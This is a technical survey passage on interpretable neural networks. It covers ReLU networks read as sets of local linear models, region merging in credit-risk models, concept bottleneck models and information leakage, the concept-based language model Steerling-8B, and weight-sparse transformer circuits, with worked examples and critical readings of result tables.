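Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to tell two equally common groups of values apart. As β increases during training, the network loses distinctions, starting with the least useful. This gives the designer a series of models that range from using all the input information to using none.

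With about two bits in total, the bike rental model could distinguish commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and roughly separate hot from cold. It didn't use the season or whether it was a working day. With four bits, it also used working days and predicted about as well as a neural additive model. With few restrictions, its RMSE was 38.0, compared with 99.9 for the neural additive model and 49.8 for a tree-based network with pairwise interactions. On one dataset of hospital patient outcomes, however, this approach had an AUC of 0.802, against 0.817 for the neural additive model.

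The method shows which feature values the network can distinguish, but not how the differences affect its predictions. A lender could learn that its model distinguishes credit scores below 640 from those above, but not whether a lower score raised a particular applicant's predicted risk. Murphy and Bassett therefore recommend combining the method with others, for example by using it to find a smaller set of features for a model whose effects people can read.

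## Reading a ReLU network as a set of linear models

The networks described so far are readable because their architecture limits which features can act together. An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit, yet anyone who has its weights can write down exactly how the inputs affect a given prediction. The ReLU function consists of two straight pieces, so a network of ReLU units consists of straight pieces too. The network applies a linear formula to each borrower's features, much like a linear regression, but different borrowers can get different formulas, and a network may have thousands of them.

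### A network with four formulas

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = 2h₁ − h₂

A unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The list of which units are on and off is the activation pattern, and all inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. This network has four regions:

| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Output |
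|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ |
| Off | Off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

With both units on, ReLU leaves their values unchanged, so the output is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5, both units equal 0.4, and the network and the formula both give 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Each of the four formulas is a local linear model. Neighbouring formulas give the same value where their regions meet, so the output is continuous.

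### The formula for deeper networks

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for any number of layers. For each layer, they write the activation pattern as a matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D has the same effect as applying ReLU. With two hidden layers, the calculation is:

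first layer = D₁(W₀x + b₀)

second layer = D₂(W₁ × first layer + b₁)

output = w × second layer + b₂

Here W₀, W₁ and w hold the weights, and b₀, b₁ and b₂ are the added constants. Substituting each line into the next gives:

output = (w D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀) x + (w D₂ W₁ D₁ b₀ + w D₂ b₁ + b₂)

The first bracket contains one coefficient per feature, and the second is the constant. With a single hidden layer, the coefficients are w D₁ W₀. In the small network, w is (2, −1) and the rows of W₀ are (1, 1) and (1, −1). With both units on, the coefficients are 2 × (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3), as in the table. If only h₁ is off, D₁ zeroes the first row of W₀, and the coefficients are (−1, 1).

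Every unit adds one linear inequality to a region's description, so each region is convex with flat sides. In one example from Sudjianto and colleagues, the two units in the first layer cut a plane into four parts. The four units in the second layer then cut those parts into 11, 5, 5 and 1 regions, 22 in total. Six units have 64 conceivable on/off patterns, but only 22 of them occur in this network.

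The number of possible regions grows very quickly with the size of the network. A single layer of 40 units can divide the space of 35 features into about 1.1 trillion regions. Aletheia, the toolkit that Sudjianto and colleagues built, therefore analyzes only the regions that contain training data. It runs every training row through the network, records the row's activation pattern and calculates one formula for each distinct pattern, so there are never more formulas than rows.

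### When almost every applicant has a separate formula

Sudjianto and colleagues tried Aletheia on FICO's HELOC data, which covers 9,871 credit applicants and has 35 features. They trained a network with four layers of 40 units on 80% of the applicants, about 7,900 people. These applicants fell into 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 regions must have contained just one person. In total, 98.2% of the regions contained either a single applicant or several with the same outcome.

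All 7,423 formulas are exact, but few people would read them, and most are supported by almost no data from their own regions. Data from one applicant can't show how risk changes with 35 features, and data from a region where everyone repaid can't show what separates good borrowers from bad ones. Two similar applicants may also fall into different regions and get different coefficients.

An exact formula can also mislead people about what would change a prediction. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the formula for one input at a time, because they consider extracting every region impractical for all but very small networks. They recommend that developers use it for exact what-if analysis, changing a feature and calculating the new output. This works only while the input stays in the same region.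 In the small network, the point (0.6, 0.5) has both units on and an output of 0.1. If x₁ drops to 0.4, the same formula gives −0.1, but both units are now off and the true output is 0. Because the HELOC network has nearly as many regions as applicants, most applicants are probably close to a boundary.

But the HELOC formulas had a lot in common. Sudjianto and colleagues took the formulas from the ten largest regions and applied each one to the whole training set. Six of them had similar coefficients and ranked applicants poorly within their own region but well across the full set. The network seems to have split one linear relationship into thousands of slightly different versions.

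### Penalising weights

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend adding an L1 penalty on the network's weights during training to reduce the number of regions. They illustrate this with 2,000 points that form two noisy circles, one inside the other. A network trained without the penalty had 530 regions on data of this kind. With a suitable penalty, just over ten non-constant formulas remained.

But setting a weight to zero doesn't always remove a region. Setting the weight on x₂ in the small network's second unit to zero would change h₂ to max(0, x₁). This would rotate the unit's boundary but leave four regions. Removing h₂ from the output would leave only two different formulas.

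Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, even found more regions with an L1 penalty than without one, an average of 8,560 against 6,717. They trained networks with five layers of 25 units to reproduce a hilly surface over two variables, repeating each training five times. The penalty was very weak, and a stronger one might have reversed the result. A designer should therefore count the regions after training rather than assume the penalty has reduced them.

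### Merging and flattening

Another remedy is to merge similar regions after training. The method from Sudjianto and colleagues has five steps:

1. Find the centre of each region by averaging its training rows.
2. Link each region to the regions with the nearest centres. Start with about 1% of all regions as neighbours, and add more until the links connect every region.
3. Treat each region as a group, then repeatedly join linked groups with similar coefficients and constants until K groups remain. Try several values of K between 1 and 20.
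4. Add any group with fewer than about 30 rows to its nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to each group, with a penalty if there are many features.

The last step produces a new model, so the merged formulas no longer describe the original network exactly. Because each regression is separate, predictions can also jump at the border between two groups. The lender still needs the original network to assign new borrowers to groups.

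Flattening removes that need by building a network with one hidden layer and one unit per group. Each unit starts with one group's coefficients, and the whole network is then trained further. A unit may be active for borrowers outside its original group, so several formulas can add up for one borrower. Three units can produce up to eight activation patterns, which may be harder to read than three separate regressions.

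Sudjianto and colleagues compared the versions on test data, averaging over 100 repetitions. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Task | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave with changing frequency (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.3 |
| Two circles (AUC) | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 4.0 |
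| HELOC credit data (AUC) | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.6 |

They describe the merged models as still close to the originals. This is fair for house prices, but merging raised the error on the wave by 48%. The wave and the circles are both strongly curved, and ten straight pieces fit a curve less closely than hundreds do.

On HELOC, merging did not reduce predictive performance. In the run with 7,423 regions, it left a single group, so one penalised logistic regression could replace the whole network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the deep network was too complicated for these data. A lender could reach the same conclusion with less work by fitting a logistic regression first.

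### Segments with visible rules

Even after merging, nobody can easily say why a borrower belongs to one group and not another, because membership depends on all the units' boundaries. A single-index model tree makes the segments explicit by splitting borrowers as an ordinary decision tree does and then fitting a single-index model in each leaf. For example, the tree might first split on whether a borrower has missed a payment, and each branch would lead to a different weighted sum of features and a different curve. A loan officer can check which leaf a borrower falls into and object if a split seems unreasonable.

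Sudjianto and Zhang give single-index model trees and sparse ReLU networks the same overall ratings, four stars for local interpretation and two and a half for global interpretation. Within each region of a ReLU network, every feature has a straight-line effect, but the borders between regions are complicated. The tree has simpler borders, but each leaf contains a curve over a weighted sum. Because the tree splits on simple questions, it would need a staircase of many splits to approximate a diagonal border such as x₁ + x₂ = 1, although the weighted sums in the leaves can reduce the number needed.

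Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, keep the network's segments but add a readable rule for them. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep network, then group inputs with similar activation patterns and fit a linear model to each group. A separate logistic regression, which they call the gate, predicts the group from the original features. The gate's coefficients explain why an input belongs to a group, and the linear model explains the prediction. Their results on tables of data were:

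| Task | Linear or logistic regression | REALM | Deep network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 0.461 |
| Forest cover type (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.986 |

REALM was more accurate than a single linear model but clearly less accurate than the deep network. Cheng and colleagues call it the strongest interpretable model on all three tasks, but they didn't compare it with GAMI-Net or an explainable boosting machine. The additive model they did compare it with had a larger error than linear regression on bike rentals and house prices. An additive model can fit straight lines too, so it would probably have been more accurate with better settings.

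The house price model used 150 groups, and 150 linear models are hard to read. The gate also had an AUC of only 0.738 at predicting which group a house belonged to, compared with at least 0.988 on the other two tasks.

More groups can fit a curve more closely, but each group then has less data, and a small change in an input is more likely to move it to another group. Cheng and colleagues analyse these switches for an idealised linear gate, which puts each input in the group with the highest score. An input's margin is the gap between its two highest scores. With K groups and random errors in the inputs, their bound on the chance of a switch is useful only if the margin exceeds a multiple of √(2 ln(K − 1)). Going from 10 to 150 groups raises that threshold by about half. On bike-rental data, the error was lowest with 10 groups and rose with more.

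### The home-lending study

Sudjianto and Zhang tested the whole procedure on US home loans from 2004 to 2014. Their sample had 16,000 cases, half of them defaults. Some loans were observed more than once, so they put all observations of each loan in the same set (training, validation or test) so that the network couldn't score well by recognising loans it had already seen. The features included the current credit score, a forecast of LTV, delinquency status and economic figures such as growth in personal income.

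The network had two hidden layers of five units each. The ten units could have 1,024 activation patterns, but the training data produced only 62 regions. Of these, 14 (23%) contained only one case or cases that all had the same outcome. The largest region had 2,303 cases and the next largest 615. Credit score and LTV were the most important features, and predicted risk fell with credit score and rose with LTV, as lenders would expect.

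Merging reduced the 62 regions to three groups, each with its own penalised logistic regression:

| Group | Training cases | Share of defaults | Most important features | AUC within the group | AUC of its formula on all training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46.0% | Credit score and LTV | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90.4% | Delinquency status | 0.680 | 0.584 |
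| High credit quality | 219 | 14.6% | Whether the loan began before or after the financial crisis | 0.987 | 0.736 |

Sudjianto and Zhang also flattened the merged model into a network with three hidden units. The overall results were:

| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.8476 | 0.8316 |
| Three merged groups | 0.8532 | 0.8388 |
| Flattened network | 0.8538 | 0.8368 |

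They conclude that most of the 62 regions were redundant. Their figures suggest that even three groups may be too many. The middle group's formula alone had an AUC of 0.854 across all the training cases, about the same as the three formulas together. A single logistic regression might have ranked borrowers just as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

The improvement from merging is also uncertain. The paper's text reports a test AUC of 84.29% for the original network, but its table reports 0.8316. If the higher figure is correct, merging slightly reduced the AUC. Even if the table is correct, the gain of 0.007 is weak evidence, because the study reports only one split of the data and no margin of error. Sudjianto and colleagues had published identical regions and AUCs a year earlier, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment, although the earlier one described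 the source data as a million rows with 55 predictors. The later paper therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

Half the sample defaulted, compared with fewer than 1% of the cases in the original data, so the predicted probabilities are far too high for real borrowers. If the true rate is 1%, a lender would have to subtract about 4.6 from the log-odds, and the group with a 90.4% default rate in the sample would have a rate of about 9% in practice. This correction leaves the AUC unchanged.

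The network was also tiny, with 10 hidden units compared with 160 in the HELOC network. This example shows that a designer can make a ReLU network readable by keeping it small from the start. It does not test whether merging would work as well on a large credit network with a strongly curved risk pattern.

### What a change of sign means

To compare regions, a reviewer can draw a parallel coordinate plot, which has a vertical axis for each feature and a line for each region. The line crosses each axis at that region's coefficient. The features need a common scale, and the reviewer should leave out regions with only one case or one outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest reading the plot as follows:

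- If most of a feature's coefficients are large and have the same sign, the feature matters and probably has a one-way effect.
- If they are large but have different signs, the effect is curved or depends on other features.
- If they are close to zero, the designer can probably drop the feature.

In the small network, the coefficients of x₂ are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so raising x₂ never lowers the output. The coefficients of x₁ are 1, 2, −1 and 0, and the −1 applies when x₁ is larger than x₂ and their sum is at most 1. If experts expect risk to rise with x₁, the reviewer should check whether any real borrowers fall into that region.

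Some changes of sign are real. In the two-circles data, the outcome depends on a point's distance from the centre, so moving up brings a point below the centre closer to it but takes a point above the centre further away. After merging, Sudjianto and colleagues estimated the coefficient of x₂ as 4.1 in one group (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.9) and −3.5 in another (−5.4 to −1.6), so noise alone is unlikely to explain the change of sign. But they used the same data to form the groups and estimate the coefficients, which usually makes such intervals too narrow.

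In the home-lending model, predicted risk fell with a longer prediction horizon for borrowers of low credit quality but rose for those of high credit quality. Sudjianto and Zhang consider this consistent with credit theory, since a weak borrower who has survived for a long time is less likely to default. However, the high-quality group had only about 32 defaults in the training data, too few to estimate many coefficients reliably.

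Near-duplicate features can also make a coefficient's sign change between regions, because the network may rely on one feature in some regions and on the other elsewhere. A reviewer can check for this by removing one of them and retraining. If the sign still changes, the reviewer can then check whether the same pattern appears in a new sample.

Even if all the signs agree, the reviewer has checked only the regions that contain training data. A new borrower may fall into a region with no past borrowers, where the coefficient could have the wrong sign. Unless the network's weights guarantee monotonicity, someone has to check the empty regions too.

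### Counting and checking every region

Researchers don't agree on how to count regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in common use. For one network with two inputs and six units, the count is 3, 4, 5 or 7, depending on the definition. It is 3 if you count distinct linear formulas, and 7 if you count every activation pattern, including some that occur only along a line. A lender comparing networks should use the same definition for all of them.

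Counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can count the regions of every network in time polynomial in the network's size. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is hard.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be simpler near the data. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the linear regions are packed where inputs are likely to occur. They prove that this density is lower in networks that learn to represent their inputs with few dimensions, and they analyse how training pushes networks in that direction. The number of regions can still be far too high for a human reader, as it is in the HELOC network.

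Plate and colleagues reduce the number of regions after training without fitting new regressions. They find units that are off for at least 90% of sampled inputs, shift their constants so they stay off, and delete them. They then merge units with nearly identical outputs and fix units that are almost always on. After each change, they adjust the next layer to compensate for the average error. On the hilly surface, this removed about 16% of the regions from networks trained without a penalty and 18% from those trained with one. They wanted to speed up the search for a network's highest or lowest output. The thousands of remaining regions would still be too many to read.

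Software can check more regions than a person can read. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) checks a ReLU network region by region to prove that a physical system returns to its resting state. It trains the network so that its output is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increasing as the system moves. It then lists the network's regions in parallel, more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and tests each one separately. Since the network is linear within a region, its lowest value there lies at a corner, so testing the corners is enough to show that the output is positive. In one example with eight hidden units, the program found violations in 10 of 16 regions. It uses these counterexamples to train the network further, then checks again until none remain.

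A lender could use the same loop to check that predicted risk never rises with the credit score. The test in each region would be simpler, because only the sign of the credit score's coefficient matters. If that coefficient were zero or negative in every region within the permitted range of inputs, the network would be monotonic in the credit score across that range, since its output has no jumps. But the program would have to list all those regions, and their number can grow very quickly with the number of features, so this is most practical for small networks.

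## Building interpretable structure into networks for text and images

A credit score means the same thing in every row of a lender's table, but the top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a roof in the next, so a curve for that pixel would be uninformative. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the meaning of pixels and words depends on their arrangement.

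Sudjianto and Zhang's method starts with features that people can interpret, but raw pixels and words provide few of them. Barbiero and colleagues note that additive models and decision trees depend on the assumption that their inputs already match human concepts. For images and text, the designer has to create such concepts in an inner layer of the network, then constrain how the output depends on them.

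### Concept bottlenecks and corrections

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, works in two steps:

input x → concept scores c = φ(x) → output y = ψ(c)

The first step, φ, is usually a large neural network that scores each named concept. The second, ψ, is often just a weighted sum of those scores. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of recognising a cat from concepts such as whiskers and a tail.

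Suppose a lender uses photographs to decide which houses need a surveyor's visit, with this formula as the second step:

log-odds of needing a visit = −2 + 3 × roof damage + 4 × boarded windows + 2 × cracked walls

For one house, the network gives scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The total is −2 + 2.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5, or a probability of 82%. A loan officer sees from the photograph that the "damage" is the shadow of a tree and changes the damage score from 0.9 to 0. The total falls to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. The officer can make this correction without retraining the network or knowing how it processes pixels.

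Training requires a label for every concept as well as the final outcome. A designer can train both steps together by minimising:

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss then also shapes the concept scores, which can make them less accurate measures of the concepts they are named after. Koh and colleagues' alternative is to train the second step on the true concept labels. That step then can't learn to rely on quirks in the predicted scores, but it also isn't trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

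Human labeling is expensive, so many designers get labels from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often disagreed about which copy was redder, and two of them could change their answer when the two pictures swapped places. The researchers repaired one model's ranking without retraining the model. They sorted some reference pictures by redness, then gave each test picture the rank of the reference picture that the model's image encoder placed nearest to it. The new ranking was perfect, so the encoder had captured redness even though the model's answers were unreliable. A ranking of roof damage would be harder to repair this way, because someone would first have to put the reference pictures in order.

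### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. In joint training, the lender's network might learn to score damaged roofs at 0.7 on expensive streets and 0.9 elsewhere. An officer would read both as "damaged", but the log-odds differ by 0.6. If the officer then corrects either score to 1, the correction also removes the information about the street, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the roof.

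Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage between concepts, where one score holds extra information about another concept, from leakage about the task and from bypasses that let the output depend on something other than the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the first two for four designs. Each measure is zero if the predicted scores carry no more information than the true concept values would:

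| Design | Extra information about the outcome | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model's scores leak little, but it looks almost perfect only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. The figures come from one training run per design, so the small gap between concept embeddings and the probabilistic bottleneck may be noise.

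To measure bypasses, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trains a classifier, called a probe, to identify birds from a model's concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the probe's. For concept embeddings, the gap was 7.23 percentage points under one method of evaluating the concepts and 15.31 under another, which means that much of their accuracy depended on information outside the concept scores. A plain bottleneck had a gap of 3.61 points under the first method, but this is harder to interpret because a plain bottleneck's output depends only on its concept scores by design. Part of that gap may exist because the probe was a weaker classifier than the model's own output layer.

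Some designers deliberately add a bypass, known as a side channel or residual, because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything that helps predict the outcome. This second source of information usually raises accuracy but makes corrections less effective. If the lender's model had a side channel that added 1.4 to the log-odds because of the same dark patch on the roof, removing the false damage would leave a total of 0.2 and a probability of 55%, not 23%. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that some existing designs pass a correction on to related concepts, but none passes it on to a residual that depends on the corrected concept.

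### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A bottleneck for classifying text can be very small. Butler and colleagues' method, in which a language model answers ten named yes-or-no questions and a logistic regression uses the answers, also works on text. They found that it classified 81.3% of news stories correctly, against 89.7% when the same language model chose the topic directly. On seven emotions in online comments, the method did slightly better than the direct choice, at 41.0% against 38.7%, but the difference was within the variation between test samples.

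Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

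The team first needed concept labels for the training text. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label every passage. When people rated how well different names fitted the words associated with a concept, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training combines the scores of the individual tokens:

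chance that the concept occurs = 1 − (1 − score of token 1) × (1 − score of token 2) × …

Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give the passage a 0.75 chance of containing the concept. The network can satisfy a label by detecting the concept at any one token.

Just before the output, Steerling splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Every concept has its own direction, which the network multiplies by the concept's score. The network learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are about three of them for each named one. Because the output layer is linear, each candidate token's score is also a sum of three parts, and a reader can see how much any concept added to it. After the final stage of pretraining, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

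This split is exact, but Madsen and colleagues define the residual as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were useless. The size of each part matters more. Their main measure, concept contribution, is:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

Steerling's average on this measure is 0.876, up from 0.62 early in training. The measure counts unnamed concepts as fully as named ones. If the named concepts add 2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the residual 1, the contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, although named concepts supply only a quarter of the total. An average of 0.876 means that about an eighth of the score comes from the residual, but the share from named concepts can't be determined from it. Removing the residual would automatically raise the measure to 1. Madsen and colleagues tried this, but the model lost too much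 capability, so they kept the residual.

### What the concepts cost and whether they give control

On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged about 58%. The gap was wider after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged about 45%. The models also differ in their training data, so neither gap measures how much the concepts alone lower the scores.

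Madsen and colleagues trained a series of much smaller models, each type with and without the concept layer, which gives a fairer comparison. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence for this is mixed. The layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a nominal size of ten million, but only 4% in Steerling, so it handicaps the smallest models most and makes improvement with size look faster than it is. For ordinary left-to-right models, the fitted curves imply a lower final loss with the concept layer (1.19) than without it (1.86), which is hard to believe because the layer is an added constraint. The curves did predict Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

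A designer might accept some loss of accuracy in return for being able to correct the model. Guide Labs steers Steerling by adding a concept's direction to its internal vectors. In tests on 72 concepts, a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt did (1.25 versus 0.91) but produced worse text (1.06 versus 1.59), though the prompting scores came from an earlier version of the model.

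In a less encouraging outside test, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised medical emergencies and other hazards. In the cases that physicians wrote for the study, it missed 85 hazards and detected 47. The researchers then changed the scores of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but caused the model to miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had detected. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of changing the hazard-related concepts.

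The test may understate what Steerling can do. Basu and colleagues replaced concept scores directly, whereas Guide Labs adds directions in earlier layers and trains the model to respond to them. Steerling's answers also seem to have been sampled randomly, so some would have changed under any intervention. Recognising an emergency also takes more than mentioning the right concepts. Still, a hospital that bought the model for its readable concepts would probably expect to correct mistakes by changing concept scores, roughly as Basu and colleagues did.

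### Deriving the constraints from symmetries

Designers have mostly invented bottlenecks, side channels and penalties one at a time. Barbiero and colleagues try to derive them from a theory, the Standard Interpretable Model. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. From this they derive three symmetries, or rules about what must stay the same when something else changes. For the lender's photographs, these are:

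- If a person thinks that a change to a photograph increases the roof damage, the model's score for roof damage must rise too.
- If a change to the photograph alters no concept score, it must not alter the output.
- The output must depend on the concepts in a way that the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

Each rule becomes a constraint that software can measure. For the second, take the gradient of the output, which records how the output responds to a small change in each input, and scale it to length 1. Then find the part of it that lies in the directions that change the concepts. With a single output:

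violation = 1 − (length of that part)²

In a picture with two pixels, suppose the concepts respond only to the first and the output's scaled gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The violation is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It would be 0 if the output also responded only to the first pixel. For the third rule, a function f of one concept is a straight line if averaging its values on either side of any point returns its value at that point:

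½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c)

The function c² fails because the average is c² + δ².

Building the second and third rules into the architecture makes the output a weighted sum of concept scores, which is the original concept bottleneck. So far, then, the theory mainly justifies a known design. The first rule is the hardest to build in. Every concept-based model that Barbiero and colleagues survey either relies on training to satisfy it or corrects violations afterwards.

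The theory adds more when a bottleneck needs a residual. In the recommended design, the interpretable part trains on its own loss, as if it were the whole model. The residual learns to correct the remaining errors, but its training can't alter the interpretable part. Switching the residual off therefore leaves the same bottleneck that training it alone would have produced. A second requirement is that correcting a concept should change the full model's output as much as it changes the bottleneck's, though this is enforced only through the loss.

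They compared this design with three other interpretable language models and an ordinary one, all based on the small GPT-2 architecture. They trained the models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The pure bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times the ordinary model's. Adding residuals closed most of the gap, and the new design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. It also kept most of the effect of correcting a concept, while an unconstrained residual cut that effect to about a third. A small imitation of Steerling showed the weakest effect, but steering it required a different kind of intervention.

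Barbiero and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". With its residual switched off, the new design's perplexity was similar to the pure bottleneck's, so its fluency still comes from the residual, which has no named concepts. The full model can also give different outputs for two inputs with identical concept scores, which breaks the second rule. The design is useful because it shows where the readable part ends and protects that part during training, but using only the readable part still makes the model's predictions worse.

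Researchers can also use the constraints to test existing models. When Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, wrote out its reasoning before an answer, the violation of the second rule was above 0.8, so the answer depended largely on information outside the written reasoning. For Steerling, the violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 of the 33,000 named concepts. But the researchers left the unnamed concepts out of this calculation, so it doesn't show how much of the full prediction bypasses the named ones. Keeping only 16 active concepts made the dependence simple enough to inspect but worsened the predictions. Barbiero and colleagues have analysed models as large as Steerling with the theory, but the largest they have built with it is the GPT-2-style model trained on children's stories.

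### Transformers with very few connections

Another approach simplifies the network's connections and leaves the concepts unnamed. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a list of numbers that successive layers read and update. Attention layers copy information between tokens, and the layers between them transform each token's numbers separately. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the list, so one neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks.

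In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also constrained the neurons' activations, but less strictly, leaving about a quarter nonzero.

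To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They isolated the circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a number) an on/off switch.
2. Freeze each node that is off at its average value over the training data.
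3. Train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible, until the loss reaches 0.15. At that level, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the remaining connections.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on Python code. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit badly damaged it.

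The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the matching closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably take part in other tasks too.

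A second circuit determines how many square brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a diagram of the circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

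Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but the team could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. The researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ordinary ones, so they also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, each with only four layers, and used linear maps to translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

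### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may matter elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tried to explain single weights across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of all positions. These are the shares of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text:

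| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4% |

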